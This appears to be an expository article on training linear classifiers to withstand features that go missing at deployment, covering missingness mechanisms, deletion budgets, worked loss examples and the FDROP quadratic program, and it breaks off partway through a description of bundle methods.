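# Robust classification when input features are missing at deployment

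## Training on complete inputs, predicting on incomplete ones

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from labelled examples, that sorts inputs into classes such as spam and not spam. People tend to collect the training examples carefully and then use the classifier on data that nobody has checked. One consequence is that features that were always present in the training data can be missing once the classifier is in use. Robust classification with missing features aims to bound how bad the predictions can then get, and to train classifiers for which that bound is tolerable.

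Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give the example of a medical diagnosis system trained on patients who all had every test. A hospital then uses the system on a new patient who missed one of the tests because insurance didn't cover it or the equipment was broken. The software still needs a number for that test. If the number is zero, the software computes a score as if zero were a real result, and the doctor sees no warning that the test was never done.

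### Scores, margins and masks

A feature is one input variable of a classifier, such as a pixel, a word count or a test result. A linear classifier multiplies each feature x_j by a weight w_j and adds up the products to get a score. Most also add a constant, called the bias, which is zero in the examples here. The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and -1 if it is negative. The margin is the true label y times the score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Dekel and Shamir count a margin of exactly zero as a mistake.

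The margin is a sum over features because the score is, and feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to it. If this contribution is negative, the feature moves the score for that example towards the wrong label.

The 0/1 error counts mistakes but is awkward to minimise, so training normally uses a smoother substitute. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 - margin), is zero for any margin of 1 or more, equals 1 at margin zero and keeps growing as the margin falls. It is convex, and because it is never below the 0/1 error, a low average hinge loss guarantees a low error rate on the same data. Logistic regression uses the log loss, log(1 + exp(-margin)), which never reaches zero and always decreases as the margin grows.

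A mask, or missingness pattern, is a vector m of zeros and ones with a 1 for every absent feature. If a zero takes the place of each absent value, the effect on a linear classifier is plain subtraction:

margin under m = margin on the complete input - sum of the contributions of the absent features.

The choice of zero matters because the damage depends on how far the default value is from the true one. With a default of v_j, the margin changes by y times w_j times (v_j - x_j). Zero is what a dead pixel or a deleted word produces, but it is absurd as a blood pressure in raw units. If the developers have standardised the features, zero is the training average, so losing a patient's average result barely changes the margin.

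### Gaps in training data and gaps at deployment

"Missing data" covers several problems that need different remedies. The oldest is a training set with missing values. Baharlouei, Ogudu and colleagues (2021), in *RIFLE*, describe how this happens when researchers merge datasets: one source measured features 1 to 40, another 30 to 80, and a third 70 to 100, so discarding incomplete rows would discard everything. Their method estimates averages and pairwise products from the available data, puts confidence intervals around them, and fits a model to the worst distribution within those intervals. Chen and Bidkhori (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression with Missing Data*, first fill in the missing values with estimates (imputation), then guard against errors in those estimates. Both methods address uncertainty about the distribution behind an incomplete training set. Neither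 paper examines what happens when a classifier trained on complete data loses an input at deployment, although both use the words "robust", "worst case" and "missing" and are easy to mistake for work on that problem.

In silent deletion, a feature missing at deployment is replaced by a default value, usually zero, with no indication to the classifier that it is missing. Globerson and Roweis (2006) study this case in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They note that a deleted feature could also take a random value or be marked as unavailable, but they choose zero because it fits their examples, such as a camera whose pixels die over time or a spam filter that relies on words that later disappear from spam.

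When absence is known, the classifier receives a mask showing which features are missing and can act on it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a study in which the electronic patient record calculated a patient's risk of postoperative nausea and vomiting while the patient was already under anaesthesia. The gaps in the data were visible, but the physician could no longer ask the patient anything, so the software had to handle them without help.

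Corruption replaces a feature's true value with a wrong one. Dekel and Shamir give the example of a contaminated blood sample, which turns all the blood results into noise but doesn't affect the other features. Corruption can do more harm than deletion because a wrong value can reverse a feature's contribution, while a zero only removes it.

In practice, silent deletion and corruption can occur together. QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and many British general practitioners used a version built into SystmOne, TPP's patient-record system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), the tool lacked some clinical codes even before it was integrated into SystmOne, and translating between coding schemes then introduced more errors. A missing code presumably made a patient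 with a relevant history look like a patient without one, which is silent deletion, while a mistranslated code is corruption. The errors affected some 260,000 to 270,000 patients. The harm seems to have been slight, since most scores changed only a little and the British regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low. According to guidance to doctors published by Pulse, scores were correct whenever a clinician cleared the form and typed in the patient's data by hand, which places the fault in the transfer of data from the record to the calculator.

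Recent work usually specifies which problem it addresses. *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) runs separate experiments for values missing at prediction time and for incomplete training data followed by clean deployment. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) considers models that are trained on complete inputs and then lose a whole input type, such as the image that goes with a text. It allows the missing input to be represented by zeros, a masking token or a learned placeholder. This makes silent deletion and known absence hard to separate, because a special token signals that the input is missing, but only a model that saw the token in training will have learned how to respond to it.

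Robust classification with missing features mainly concerns classifiers that are trained on complete data and then lose features at deployment without any indication of which ones are missing. The most closely related problem is classification when the missing features are known, because a designer who controls the data pipeline can often pass the classifier a mask that marks them.

### Why values go missing

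Statisticians sort missing data by what the absence depends on. The definitions below follow Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*.

Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mask is independent of all the features and of the outcome. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result for reasons unrelated to the patient.

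Values are missing at random (MAR) if, given the recorded values, the mask does not depend on the unrecorded ones. The name is misleading because the mask may still depend on the recorded values. For example, if a clinic always records age but measures cholesterol only in patients over fifty, whether cholesterol is missing depends only on age.

Everything else is missing not at random (MNAR): even after taking account of what is on record, the absence still depends on something that isn't. Catoire and colleagues describe an emergency department that wants to predict severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to say. The medication entry is then blank because of the very outcome the model is meant to predict. (In a training file that already lists the diagnoses, these same gaps could count as MAR, since they depend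 on a recorded value. At the bedside the diagnosis is the unknown.)

Catoire and colleagues use the term "missingness shift" for a difference in the missingness mechanism between development, evaluation and deployment. They note that this is a particular risk when developers make a special effort to collect measurements that won't be available in use. Training on complete inputs is the extreme case. Every missingness mask in the training data is all zeros, so the data contain no information about which features will be missing later, or why.

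The main advantage of a worst-case approach is that the designer doesn't have to model why features are missing. If the designer can bound the loss over every mask in some allowed collection (an uncertainty set), the bound holds whether the gaps are MCAR, MAR or MNAR, as long as the real mask belongs to the collection. The approach is somewhat pessimistic, since the worst mask may be rare.

There is some evidence that gaps in the inputs to deployed systems are not random. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems through 18 to 24 months of routine use at one healthcare organisation. In the two that used live patient records, missing inputs increased most among recent vital signs, laboratory values still pending at the time of prediction, and documentation that staff had not yet completed. These are plausibly among the most informative inputs for predicting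 sepsis or sudden deterioration.

### Two classifiers with the same record

If an example has features x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and true label y = +1, each feature's contribution equals its weight.

| Classifier | Weights | Margin, complete input | Hinge loss, complete input | Margin without feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (3, 0.2, 0.2, -0.4) | 3.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Spread | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 2.8 | 0 | 2.1 |

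Both classifiers label the complete input correctly with zero hinge loss, and the concentrated one even has the lower log loss, about 0.049 versus 0.059. If the first feature is missing, the concentrated classifier has no information left to base a prediction on, while the spread classifier is still correct by a comfortable margin.

Accuracy on complete test data, however much there is, can't show how much damage a deletion will do, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the total margin and the damage depends on how that total divides into contributions. For example, if two sensors always agree, classifiers that give them weights (0.7, 0.7), (1.4, 0) and (3, -1.6) all compute 1.4 times the shared reading, so they have the same score, accuracy and loss on every complete input. If the first sensor fails and reads zero, their scores become 0.7, 0 and -1.6 times the remaining sensor's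 reading. For a positive reading and a true label of +1, the first classifier is still correct, the second is undecided and the third is wrong. The loss on complete data is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, provided that "nothing missing" is among the allowed masks, but complete data gives no upper bound.

The two founding papers differ on whether ordinary training favours the fragile solution. Globerson and Roweis describe regularisation, a penalty on large weights, as a common way to spread weight across features, though too generic to give protection suited to the task. Dekel and Shamir say that the usual L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, favours classifiers that concentrate on the features that contribute most, and that an L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, goes further by pushing many weights to zero. Each description seems right for some data. On the single input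 above, an L2 penalty would favour the spread classifier, whose squared weights sum to 1.96, compared with 9.24 for the other. But real features are rarely equally good. If one of them matches the label perfectly, as in Dekel and Shamir's limiting case, an L2-regularised learner will probably put most of its weight on that feature, which is the right choice when the data are complete.

Globerson and Roweis show the result on artificial data with twenty features, where the rule that generates the labels gives the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of -2. They trained a support vector machine (a linear classifier that minimises hinge loss plus an L2 penalty) on complete examples, then set the first feature to zero in a growing share of the test examples. Its error rose with that share, while the error of a classifier trained to withstand the loss of any one feature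 stayed roughly constant. The test favours the robust method because the deleted feature has the largest weight, so its loss is the one that robust training most needs to guard against.

Evidence from real deployments suggests that missing features make predictions worse, but it is harder to interpret. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran twelve models silently in Stanford's live record system to predict abnormal laboratory results. All twelve did worse there than on historical data. For sodium, the AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one) fell from 0.79 to 0.71. One explanation they offer is that some data in the research warehouse was unavailable in production; others are drift and imperfect mapping between the two systems. They also found that performance rose with the number of features available. Kopanitsa found that in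 all four systems, more missing input was associated with worse calibration, meaning that the predicted risks matched the observed rates less well. Both studies report associations, and neither isolates how much of the decline missing features caused.

*The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) isolates one part of the problem, the choice of classifier, in a controlled experiment. It picked classifiers by their validation scores under one pattern of missing values and then tested them under another. The mismatch led to a worse choice on 49 of 64 datasets. The average loss was 1.14 percentage points of balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes), with a negligible loss when 5% of values were missing and a loss of 2.46 points at 30%. The pattern itself had a much larger effect. Even with the best candidate chosen every time,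 accuracy was 11.1 points lower when values disappeared in blocks than when they disappeared one at a time.

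## Uncertainty sets and budgets for missing features

A worst-case guarantee covers only the masks in its uncertainty set, M. The worst-case hinge loss on an example (x, y) is

max over m in M of max(0, 1 - margin under m).

Researchers usually describe the maximum over masks in M as the choice of an imaginary adversary who sees the weights, the example and its label, then picks the most damaging mask.

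Adding masks to M can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a bound for any larger set M' that contains M is also a bound for M. The larger set gives a stronger guarantee, but training with M' may reduce accuracy by guarding against masks that never occur.

### Why the set needs a limit

Suppose M contains every mask, including the one that deletes all the features. Under that mask, every input becomes the zero vector and every score equals the bias b. The worst-case loss of any classifier with bias b is therefore at least the loss from giving every input the score b. A classifier with zero weights has that loss under every mask, so no other weights can give a lower worst-case loss. If 40% of the emails are spam, the best choice is b = -1, which labels every email as legitimate. This gives an average hinge loss of 0.8 and an error rate of 40%.

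Globerson and Roweis limit the number of deletions to K for this reason. One of their experiments shows that a classifier can become little better than a constant guess long before all the features are gone. They used 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, 40% of them spam, and described each email by 185 terms. Their robust classifier beat the support vector machine with up to about 20 terms deleted. Beyond that, both had error rates close to that of always guessing the more common class.

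### Bertsimas and Sim's budget

The idea of limiting the adversary with a budget comes from operations research. In 1973 Soyster proposed making decisions that remain feasible when every uncertain number takes its worst value at once, which is safe but often makes the objective much worse. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) replaced that assumption with an adjustable one. Suppose a constraint has n uncertain coefficients, each with a nominal value and a largest deviation from it. The parameter Gamma, a number between 0 and n, limits how many of them can deviate at once. If Gamma is 3.5, the solution must remain feasible when any three coefficients deviate fully and a fourth deviates by half its largest deviation.

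Setting Gamma = 0 removes the uncertainty from the problem, and setting Gamma = n gives Soyster's method. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh, 2019) explains the "price of robustness" as the trade-off between the level of uncertainty and its effect on the objective.

For missing features, the uncertain quantity is the amount subtracted from the margin for feature j, which is zero if the feature is present and equals the feature's contribution if it is absent. K corresponds to Gamma. A real deletion removes the whole contribution, whereas Bertsimas and Sim allow fractions, but for a linear classifier and a whole number K the worst case is the same. This equivalence also makes the worst case easy to compute.

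Bertsimas and Sim gave each constraint a separate budget. When a support vector machine is written as an optimization problem, each training example contributes one margin constraint, so a budget per constraint becomes a budget of K deletions per example. Globerson and Roweis use the uncertainty set defined by this budget. They don't cite Bertsimas and Sim, but compare their work with earlier classifiers that allow for uncertainty about each data point's location.

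### Kinds of mask set

| Set | Which masks it contains | Who or what might cause them |
|---|---|---|
| At most K | Sum of m_j ≤ K, with a separate mask for each example | Staff skip different tests for different patients |
| Exactly K | Sum of m_j = K, with a separate mask for each example | A fixed number of readings fit into each message |
| Total importance N | Sum of v_j·m_j ≤ N, where v_j > 0 is the importance of feature j | Some inputs are much less likely to disappear than others |
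| Whole groups | Each group is entirely present or entirely absent, and at most k groups are absent | A laboratory feed goes down |
| Shared mask | One mask with sum of m_j ≤ K for all examples | A camera pixel dies |

"At most K" and "exactly K" look interchangeable, and Globerson and Roweis write "up to K" in their text while their formula fixes the number at exactly K. The difference shows up when some features hurt the prediction. Take the two classifiers from the earlier example, with x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and y = +1. The concentrated one has contributions of 3, 0.2, 0.2 and -0.4, and the spread one has four contributions of 0.7. Their worst-case hinge losses are:

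| K | Concentrated, at most K | Concentrated, exactly K | Spread, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With K = 4 and "at most K", the adversary deletes the three helpful features and keeps the harmful one, which leaves a margin of -0.4 and a loss of 1.4. Under "exactly K", the adversary must also delete the harmful feature, so the margin rises to zero and the loss falls to 1. A bound for exactly four deletions therefore doesn't cover three. The "at most" sets are nested, so the set for K = 4 contains the set for K = 3, and each also contains the corresponding "exactly K" set. "At most" is the right definition if a guarantee is meant to hold when fewer features go missing than expected.

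The slip probably made little difference in Globerson and Roweis's experiments. The two versions agree on any example with at least K features whose contributions are zero or positive, because the adversary can use leftover deletions on features that contribute nothing. Emails and scanned digits have many such features, since an email lacks most of the words in the vocabulary and most pixels in a scanned digit are blank. The distinction is more likely to matter when K is large and the input is something like a dozen laboratory results, none of them zero.

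The total-importance budget comes from the journal version of Dekel and Shamir's paper, by Dekel, Shamir and Xiao. With every v_j equal to 1 and N = K, it reduces to "at most K". Unequal values change which combinations of features the adversary can delete. With importances (3, 1, 1, 1) and N = 3, the adversary can delete either the first feature alone or any combination of the other three. This set lies inside "at most 3", so it gives a weaker guarantee, and the concentrated classifier's worst-case loss falls from 1.4 to 1. In general, a total-importance set contains all of "at most K" only if N is at least the sum of the K largest importances. Setting v_j above N prevents the adversary from deleting feature j, which suits an input that the system always has. Globerson and Roweis do the equivalent for the bias, which they write as a constant feature that the adversary may not delete.

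Group budgets describe inputs that fail together, such as the context blocks of an AI monitor. If 20 features arrive in four feeds of five, and at most one feed can fail, the set has only five masks, including the one with nothing missing. Covering the same outages with a plain count requires K = 5, and "at most 5 of 20" contains 21,700 masks. Almost all of them delete scattered features that no single outage could remove together. The plain count gives the stronger guarantee, but a designer who is confident about the groups has little reason to use it. If the groups are wrong, for example because two feeds share a power supply, the group guarantee no longer covers the outages that occur.

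A shared mask deletes the same features from every example, so the adversary compares masks by their effect on the whole dataset. When each example has its own mask, as Dekel, Shamir and Xiao also assume, the adversary can still choose the same mask for all of them, so a guarantee for separate masks covers a shared mask, but not the other way around. For example, suppose the weights are (2, 2) and there are two positive examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a margin of 2. If K = 1 and the masks are separate, the adversary deletes the first feature from the first example and the second feature from the second, for a total hinge loss of 2. A shared mask can reduce only one of the margins to 0, so the total is 1.

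A shared mask fits failures such as a dead pixel, which is missing from every later image, or a blood test that a hospital stops offering. Separate masks are easier to compute, because the adversary's best move on each example is to delete the largest contributions. With a shared mask, a deletion that hurts one example may help another, and Globerson and Roweis found no efficient way to identify the worst mask. Checking every mask works when there are few, but they report that K often needs to be around 10. Their smaller spam dataset has 57 terms, which gives about 43 billion ways to delete ten. They therefore use separate masks and accept the extra pessimism, even though the shared version fits their own camera example better.

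### How deletion differs from a norm ball

Much of the literature on robust classification uses a different uncertainty set, a norm ball, which contains every input within some distance rho of x. The adversary adds a perturbation delta whose norm is at most rho. The most that this can take off the margin is rho times the dual norm of w, which is by definition the largest value of w·delta over perturbations of norm 1. The worst-case hinge loss is therefore

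max(0, 1 - y·(w·x) + rho·(dual norm of w)).

The Euclidean (L2) norm is its own dual. If each feature can instead move independently by up to rho, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The penalty in this formula depends on w but not on x. Under deletion, the penalty is the sum of the example's largest positive contributions, up to K of them, so it varies with x. The concentrated classifier's weight vector has a Euclidean norm of about 3.04, so with rho = 1 the ball's penalty is 3.04 for every input. On x = (1, 1, 1, 1), deleting one feature reduces the margin by at most 3, which is close to the ball's penalty. On x = (0, 1, 1, -1), still with y = +1, the heavily weighted feature is already zero, so the complete margin is 0.8 and one deletion can remove at most 0.4. The worst-case loss on this input is 0.6 under deletion and 3.24 under the ball.

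If missing features are set to zero, a Euclidean ball around an input must have a radius of at least the square root of the sum of the K largest squared feature values to contain every deletion of K features. Such a ball also contains inputs in which feature values grow or change sign, which deleting features cannot cause. If one feature has a value of 10 and the others are near 1, a ball that covers the loss of the large feature also allows any small one to change by 10. Globerson and Roweis draw a similar distinction between their method, in which the uncertainty is about whether a feature exists, and one that places each data point somewhere in an ellipsoid.

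Norm balls also explain part of what ordinary regularisation does. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that a regularised support vector machine is equivalent to a robust problem in which the adversary has one budget for the whole training set. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) states that minimising the total hinge loss plus lambda times the norm of w gives the same answer as minimising the worst total hinge loss over all perturbations whose sizes, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most lambda. The equivalence requires that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Every classifier then has a positive loss on some example, and the adversary can do the most damage by using its entire budget on that example, where each unit adds the norm of w to the total loss.

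The regulariser in a support vector machine protects against a limited total amount of change to the inputs, shared across all the examples. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why regularised support vector machines generalise well. It is much less reassuring for missing features, because a dead sensor can change every example by the full value of the feature.

### Choosing K

K ought to reflect how many features will actually be absent in use. Suppose 20 features fail independently, each with probability 5%. On average one is missing, and the binomial distribution gives a probability of about 1.6% that more than three are. For a classifier trained with K = 3, this leads to a simple bound. Provided that the complete inputs still come from the training distribution, the error rate in use is at most

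(share of examples that some mask with at most K absences would turn into errors) + (probability that more than K features are absent).

Raising K lowers the second term and usually raises the first. At K = 3 the second term adds at most 1.6 percentage points, which many designers would accept.

That figure depends heavily on independence. If a single outage with a probability of 5% removes five features together, K = 3 is exceeded at least 5% of the time, whatever the other features do. If all 20 features arrive in four feeds of five, and each feed fails independently with probability 5%, each feature is still missing 5% of the time and the average number missing is still one. But the probability that more than three are missing rises to 18.5%, because any outage exceeds the budget. Raising K to 4 doesn't change this. At K = 5 the probability of exceeding the budget drops to 1.4%, and a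 group budget of one feed achieves the same 1.4% with five masks. Monitoring dashboards tend to show missing rates for individual features, which are the same whether features fail independently or by feed, so the designer needs records of which features go missing together.

In their handwritten-digit experiments, Globerson and Roweis trained on complete images with different values of K and kept the value with the lowest error on 200 held-out images. The best K grew with the number of deleted pixels but did not equal it. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels deleted, the best value was about 25. This gap makes sense because the experiment deleted pixels at random, which mostly removes pixels that matter little, while K counts deletions by an adversary who removes the most useful ones. Setting K to the expected number of missing features may therefore be too cautious if the goal is average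 accuracy.

The procedure chooses K using held-out images that went through the same deletion process as the test images. This is a practical weakness because designers often won't know before deployment how features will go missing. They then have to choose K based on a guess about future failures, and the held-out error is only as informative as that guess.

Setting K very high to be safe may make a model overly conservative. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (2025) notes this risk for the same kind of budget in forecasting with missing inputs. It proposes an adaptive version that corrects the weights when a feature is absent, which requires knowing which feature is missing. In other problems, the extra budget has no effect on the decision. Dehghani Filabadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe a power grid that can absorb only so much wind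 energy. Past that point, preparing for more wind raises the worst-case cost but leaves the operating plan unchanged. Similarly, on a single example with missing features, once K reaches the number of features with positive contributions, deleting more features cannot increase the loss. This is why the concentrated classifier's "at most K" loss stays at 1.4 from K = 3 to K = 4.

### Budgets built from data

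Budgeted sets are more than twenty years old, but Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) say in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that nobody had a principled way to construct one from observations with a performance guarantee. Their paper concerns general decision problems, such as finding a shortest path when travel times are uncertain. The data are a list of observed cost vectors. Optimising against that list directly makes every non-trivial combinatorial problem NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time. With a budgeted set, the robust problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the ordinary problem can.

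Their guarantee compares the two sets using scaling factors. Alpha is the smallest factor such that every point of the budgeted set is no larger, in any component, than alpha times some weighted average of the observations. Beta is the smallest factor such that every observation is no larger, in any component, than beta times some point of the budgeted set. An optimal solution for the budgeted set then has a worst-case cost over the observations of at most alpha times beta times the lowest achievable. In one of their illustrations, alpha is 1.18 and beta is 1.32, so the solution's worst-case cost is at most 56% above the lowest achievable. The guarantee holds for any decision problem with non-negative costs and non-negative decision variables.

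Computing beta requires solving one small linear program per observation, but computing alpha is NP-hard in general. The exact method for finding the best set was practical only for very small cases, and the experiments with it used three cost components and at most 40 observations. Fairbrother and colleagues also propose heuristics. Their outer heuristic uses the smallest observed value of each component as its lower bound and the observed range as its maximum deviation, then picks the smallest Gamma for which the set contains all the observations. In the worst case the factor equals the number of observations, but in practice it was much smaller. The heuristic finished within 21 seconds on synthetic problems with up to 100 components and 100 observations, and it gave the best guarantees of the three methods they tried on travel times for 1,318 Chicago street segments. Across 500 synthetic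 datasets, many solutions were exactly optimal even though the computed factor was above 1, so the guarantee was often looser than necessary.

If the observations are masks, the outer heuristic produces the familiar "at most K" set. For features that are sometimes present and sometimes absent, the lower bound is 0, the deviation is 1, and Gamma, which serves as K, is the largest number of features missing at once in the log. One of the paper's examples has the observations (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Read as masks, these mean that the first two features fail together and the third fails alone. The heuristic gives K = 2, which also allows the first and third to fail together, although they never do in the log. Its guarantee in this example is a factor of 2. The paper gives a better set with a factor of 1.5, but that set makes no sense for deletions because it treats the first two features as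 half absent from the start.

The approximation factor doesn't directly apply to classifiers because it requires non-negative decision variables, and contributions can be negative. It also applies to a total cost, whereas the hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, cut off at zero. Finally, the factor is relative to the observations, so the guarantee doesn't cover kinds of outage that are missing from the log, however well the set fits.

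In *Which Directions Matter?*, Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues (2026) partly address that last problem. They start from a finite list of directions in which the data might shift and choose a limited number for the uncertainty set to cover, scoring each choice by how well it covers evaluation directions such as shifts observed on held-out data. A greedy procedure, which adds the most useful direction at each step, achieves at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. They also bound the loss from leaving out the other directions and calibrate the size of the set with a rule that controls performance on new data. For missing features, the list could contain the shift each plausible outage would cause, including outages engineers expect but haven't seen yet.

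## The worst-case loss of a linear classifier

Training a classifier to withstand K deletions means finding weights for which the worst-case loss is low. Globerson and Roweis turn this into a problem that a standard solver can handle, and they call the method FDROP. It minimises

1/2 · (sum of squared weights) + C · (sum of the worst-case hinge losses on the training examples).

The first term is the L2 penalty, and the constant C sets the weight of the training losses relative to it. With K = 0, this is the ordinary support vector machine. With a larger K, each worst-case loss is a maximum over masks, and there are usually far too many to check. For example, a 28 by 28 pixel image has about 10^47 masks that delete exactly 25 pixels.

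### Which features the adversary deletes

A linear classifier makes this search easy. Write c_j for the contribution of feature j. Deleting a feature subtracts its contribution from the margin, whatever else is missing, so the adversary does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. To see why, suppose a mask deletes feature a but keeps feature b, which has a larger contribution. Deleting b instead of a would lower the margin by a further c_b - c_a, so the mask wasn't the worst one. If s is the sum of the K largest contributions, then

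worst-case hinge loss = max(0, 1 - margin on the complete input + s).

The concentrated classifier from the earlier example has contributions of 3, 0.2, 0.2 and -0.4, and a margin of 3. For K = 2 there are only six masks:

| Deleted features | Amount removed | Margin left | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3.2 | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3.2 | -0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0 |
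| 2 and 4 | -0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | -0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The worst masks remove the 3 and one of the 0.2s, which makes the prediction wrong and the hinge loss 1.2. Removing any two features from the spread classifier reduces its margin by 1.4, leaving a margin of 1.4 and a hinge loss of 0.

Finding the worst mask therefore takes one sort per example. If the budget is "at most K", the adversary also keeps any feature with a negative contribution. When features fail in groups, the same rule applies to each group's total contribution.

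Globerson and Roweis use the hinge loss and mention the log loss only as worth trying. The same mask is worst for both because neither loss increases as the margin grows, so the adversary only has to minimise the margin. The hinge loss is flat above a margin of 1, so other masks may tie with the worst one. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an adversary who can shift every feature by up to c. The worst-case log loss is then the ordinary log loss at a margin lowered by c times the sum of the absolute weights.

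After the worst two deletions, the log loss is about 0.80 for the concentrated classifier and 0.22 for the spread one, although the concentrated classifier had the lower log loss on the complete input. The rule also applies to the 0/1 error, because some allowed mask causes a mistake if and only if the smallest margin is zero or negative.

It doesn't cover the squared loss, (1 - margin)², which also penalises margins above 1. For the concentrated classifier and at most two deletions, the mask with the highest squared loss deletes only the harmful fourth feature. This raises the margin from 3 to 3.4 and the squared loss from 4 to 5.76, even though the prediction is more secure.

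### Turning the maximum into a minimum

Sorting the features' contributions gives the worst-case loss for fixed weights. Training is harder because changing the weights can change the order of the contributions. The full problem is to minimise, over the weights, a sum of maxima over masks, but standard solvers require a single minimisation. Globerson and Roweis convert the problem to this form in two steps.

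The first step is to let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, so that the adversary can delete part of a feature, while still requiring the entries to add up to K. The best fractional mask is no better for the adversary than the best mask of zeros and ones. Because K is a whole number, a mask with any fractional entries has at least two. The adversary can shift deletion from the feature with the smaller contribution to the one with the larger until one of the two entries reaches 0 or 1. This never reduces the total contribution removed, and repeating it eventually produces a mask of only zeros and ones.

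With fractional masks, finding s is a linear program, meaning that both the objective and the constraints are linear. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which turns a maximisation into a minimisation. Here the dual is

minimise K·z + v_1 + ... + v_d

subject to z + v_j ≥ c_j and v_j ≥ 0 for every feature j.

Any z and v that satisfy these constraints give an upper bound on s. Each deleted feature contributes at most z + v_j, so K deletions remove at most K·z plus the v_j of the deleted features. No v_j is negative, so this total is at most K·z plus the sum of all the v_j. By the strong duality theorem of linear programming, the lowest of these bounds equals s.

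For any given z, the best choice of v_j is the amount by which c_j exceeds z, or zero if it doesn't. So z works as a threshold. For the concentrated classifier with K = 2, different thresholds give these bounds:

| z | v | K·z + sum of v_j |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0.2, 0.2, 0) | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | (2.8, 0, 0, 0) | 3.2 |
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 6.0 |

The minimum, at z = 0.2, is 3.2, the sum of the two largest contributions. Setting z to the K-th largest contribution always gives the exact answer.

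The "exactly K" slip in the original formula is also easy to fix in the dual. Globerson and Roweis let z be negative, which corresponds to exactly K deletions. Requiring z ≥ 0 changes the budget to "at most K". For the concentrated classifier with K = 4, this moves the best threshold from -0.4 to 0, which explains the two different losses in the earlier table.

### The quadratic program

Now that s is a minimum, training can search over the weights and the dual variables together. Each training example i gets its own threshold z_i, its own values v_ij and a variable ξ_i for its loss. FDROP becomes

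minimise 1/2 · (sum of squared weights) + C · (sum of ξ_i)

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξ_i ≥ 1 - y_i·(w·x_i) + K·z_i + (sum over j of v_ij)
- ξ_i ≥ 0
- z_i + v_ij ≥ y_i·w_j·x_ij
- v_ij ≥ 0.

Minimising the losses tightens each bound wherever it affects the loss, so at the optimum every ξ_i equals the worst-case hinge loss. All the constraints are linear in the unknowns because the labels and feature values are known. The original form multiplied unknown weights by unknown mask entries. Removing those products leaves a convex quadratic program, and a solver can find its global optimum in polynomial time. The linear program in the journal version of Dekel and Shamir's paper relies on the same kind of duality.

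With n examples and d features, the program has on the order of n·d variables, while Globerson and Roweis give n + d for the standard support vector machine. For 100 images of 784 pixels, that means more than 78,400 variables instead of 884. Most constraints involve only a few variables, and Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

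Because each example has its own constraints, each can have its own K, which is useful when only one side has a reason to hide features. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) considers people who withhold information to receive a positive label, and contrasts them with FDROP's adversary, who deletes whatever harms the classifier most. A spammer may drop words that give a message away, but legitimate senders don't drop words to look like spammers. Setting K = 0 for legitimate messages would avoid guarding against deliberate deletions there, though accidental losses could still affect them.

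### Training on larger datasets

The quadratic program soon becomes too big to solve in practice. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues estimate that it would have about 10^7 variables for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Interior-point solvers, a common choice for such programs, need memory that grows with the square of the number of variables and time that grows with the cube.

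Their alternative drops the extra variables and optimizes the weights directly. For any fixed mask, the hinge loss is convex in the weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss is convex. Its slope is easy to compute because sorting finds the worst mask for each example at the current weights. An example with zero worst-case loss adds nothing to the slope, and any other example adds -y_i times its input with the K most useful features set to zero. An ordinary support vector machine would have the same slope on the damaged example. It is strictly a subgradient, because the worst-case loss has kinks where two masks tie.

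Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe one way to use these slopes in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. It is called a bundle method, and each round has four steps:

1. At the current weights, find the worst mask for every example and compute the total loss and its slope.
2. Use the two to draw a linear function that touches the total worst-case loss at the current weights. Convexity ensures that it lies on or below the worst-case loss everywhere else.
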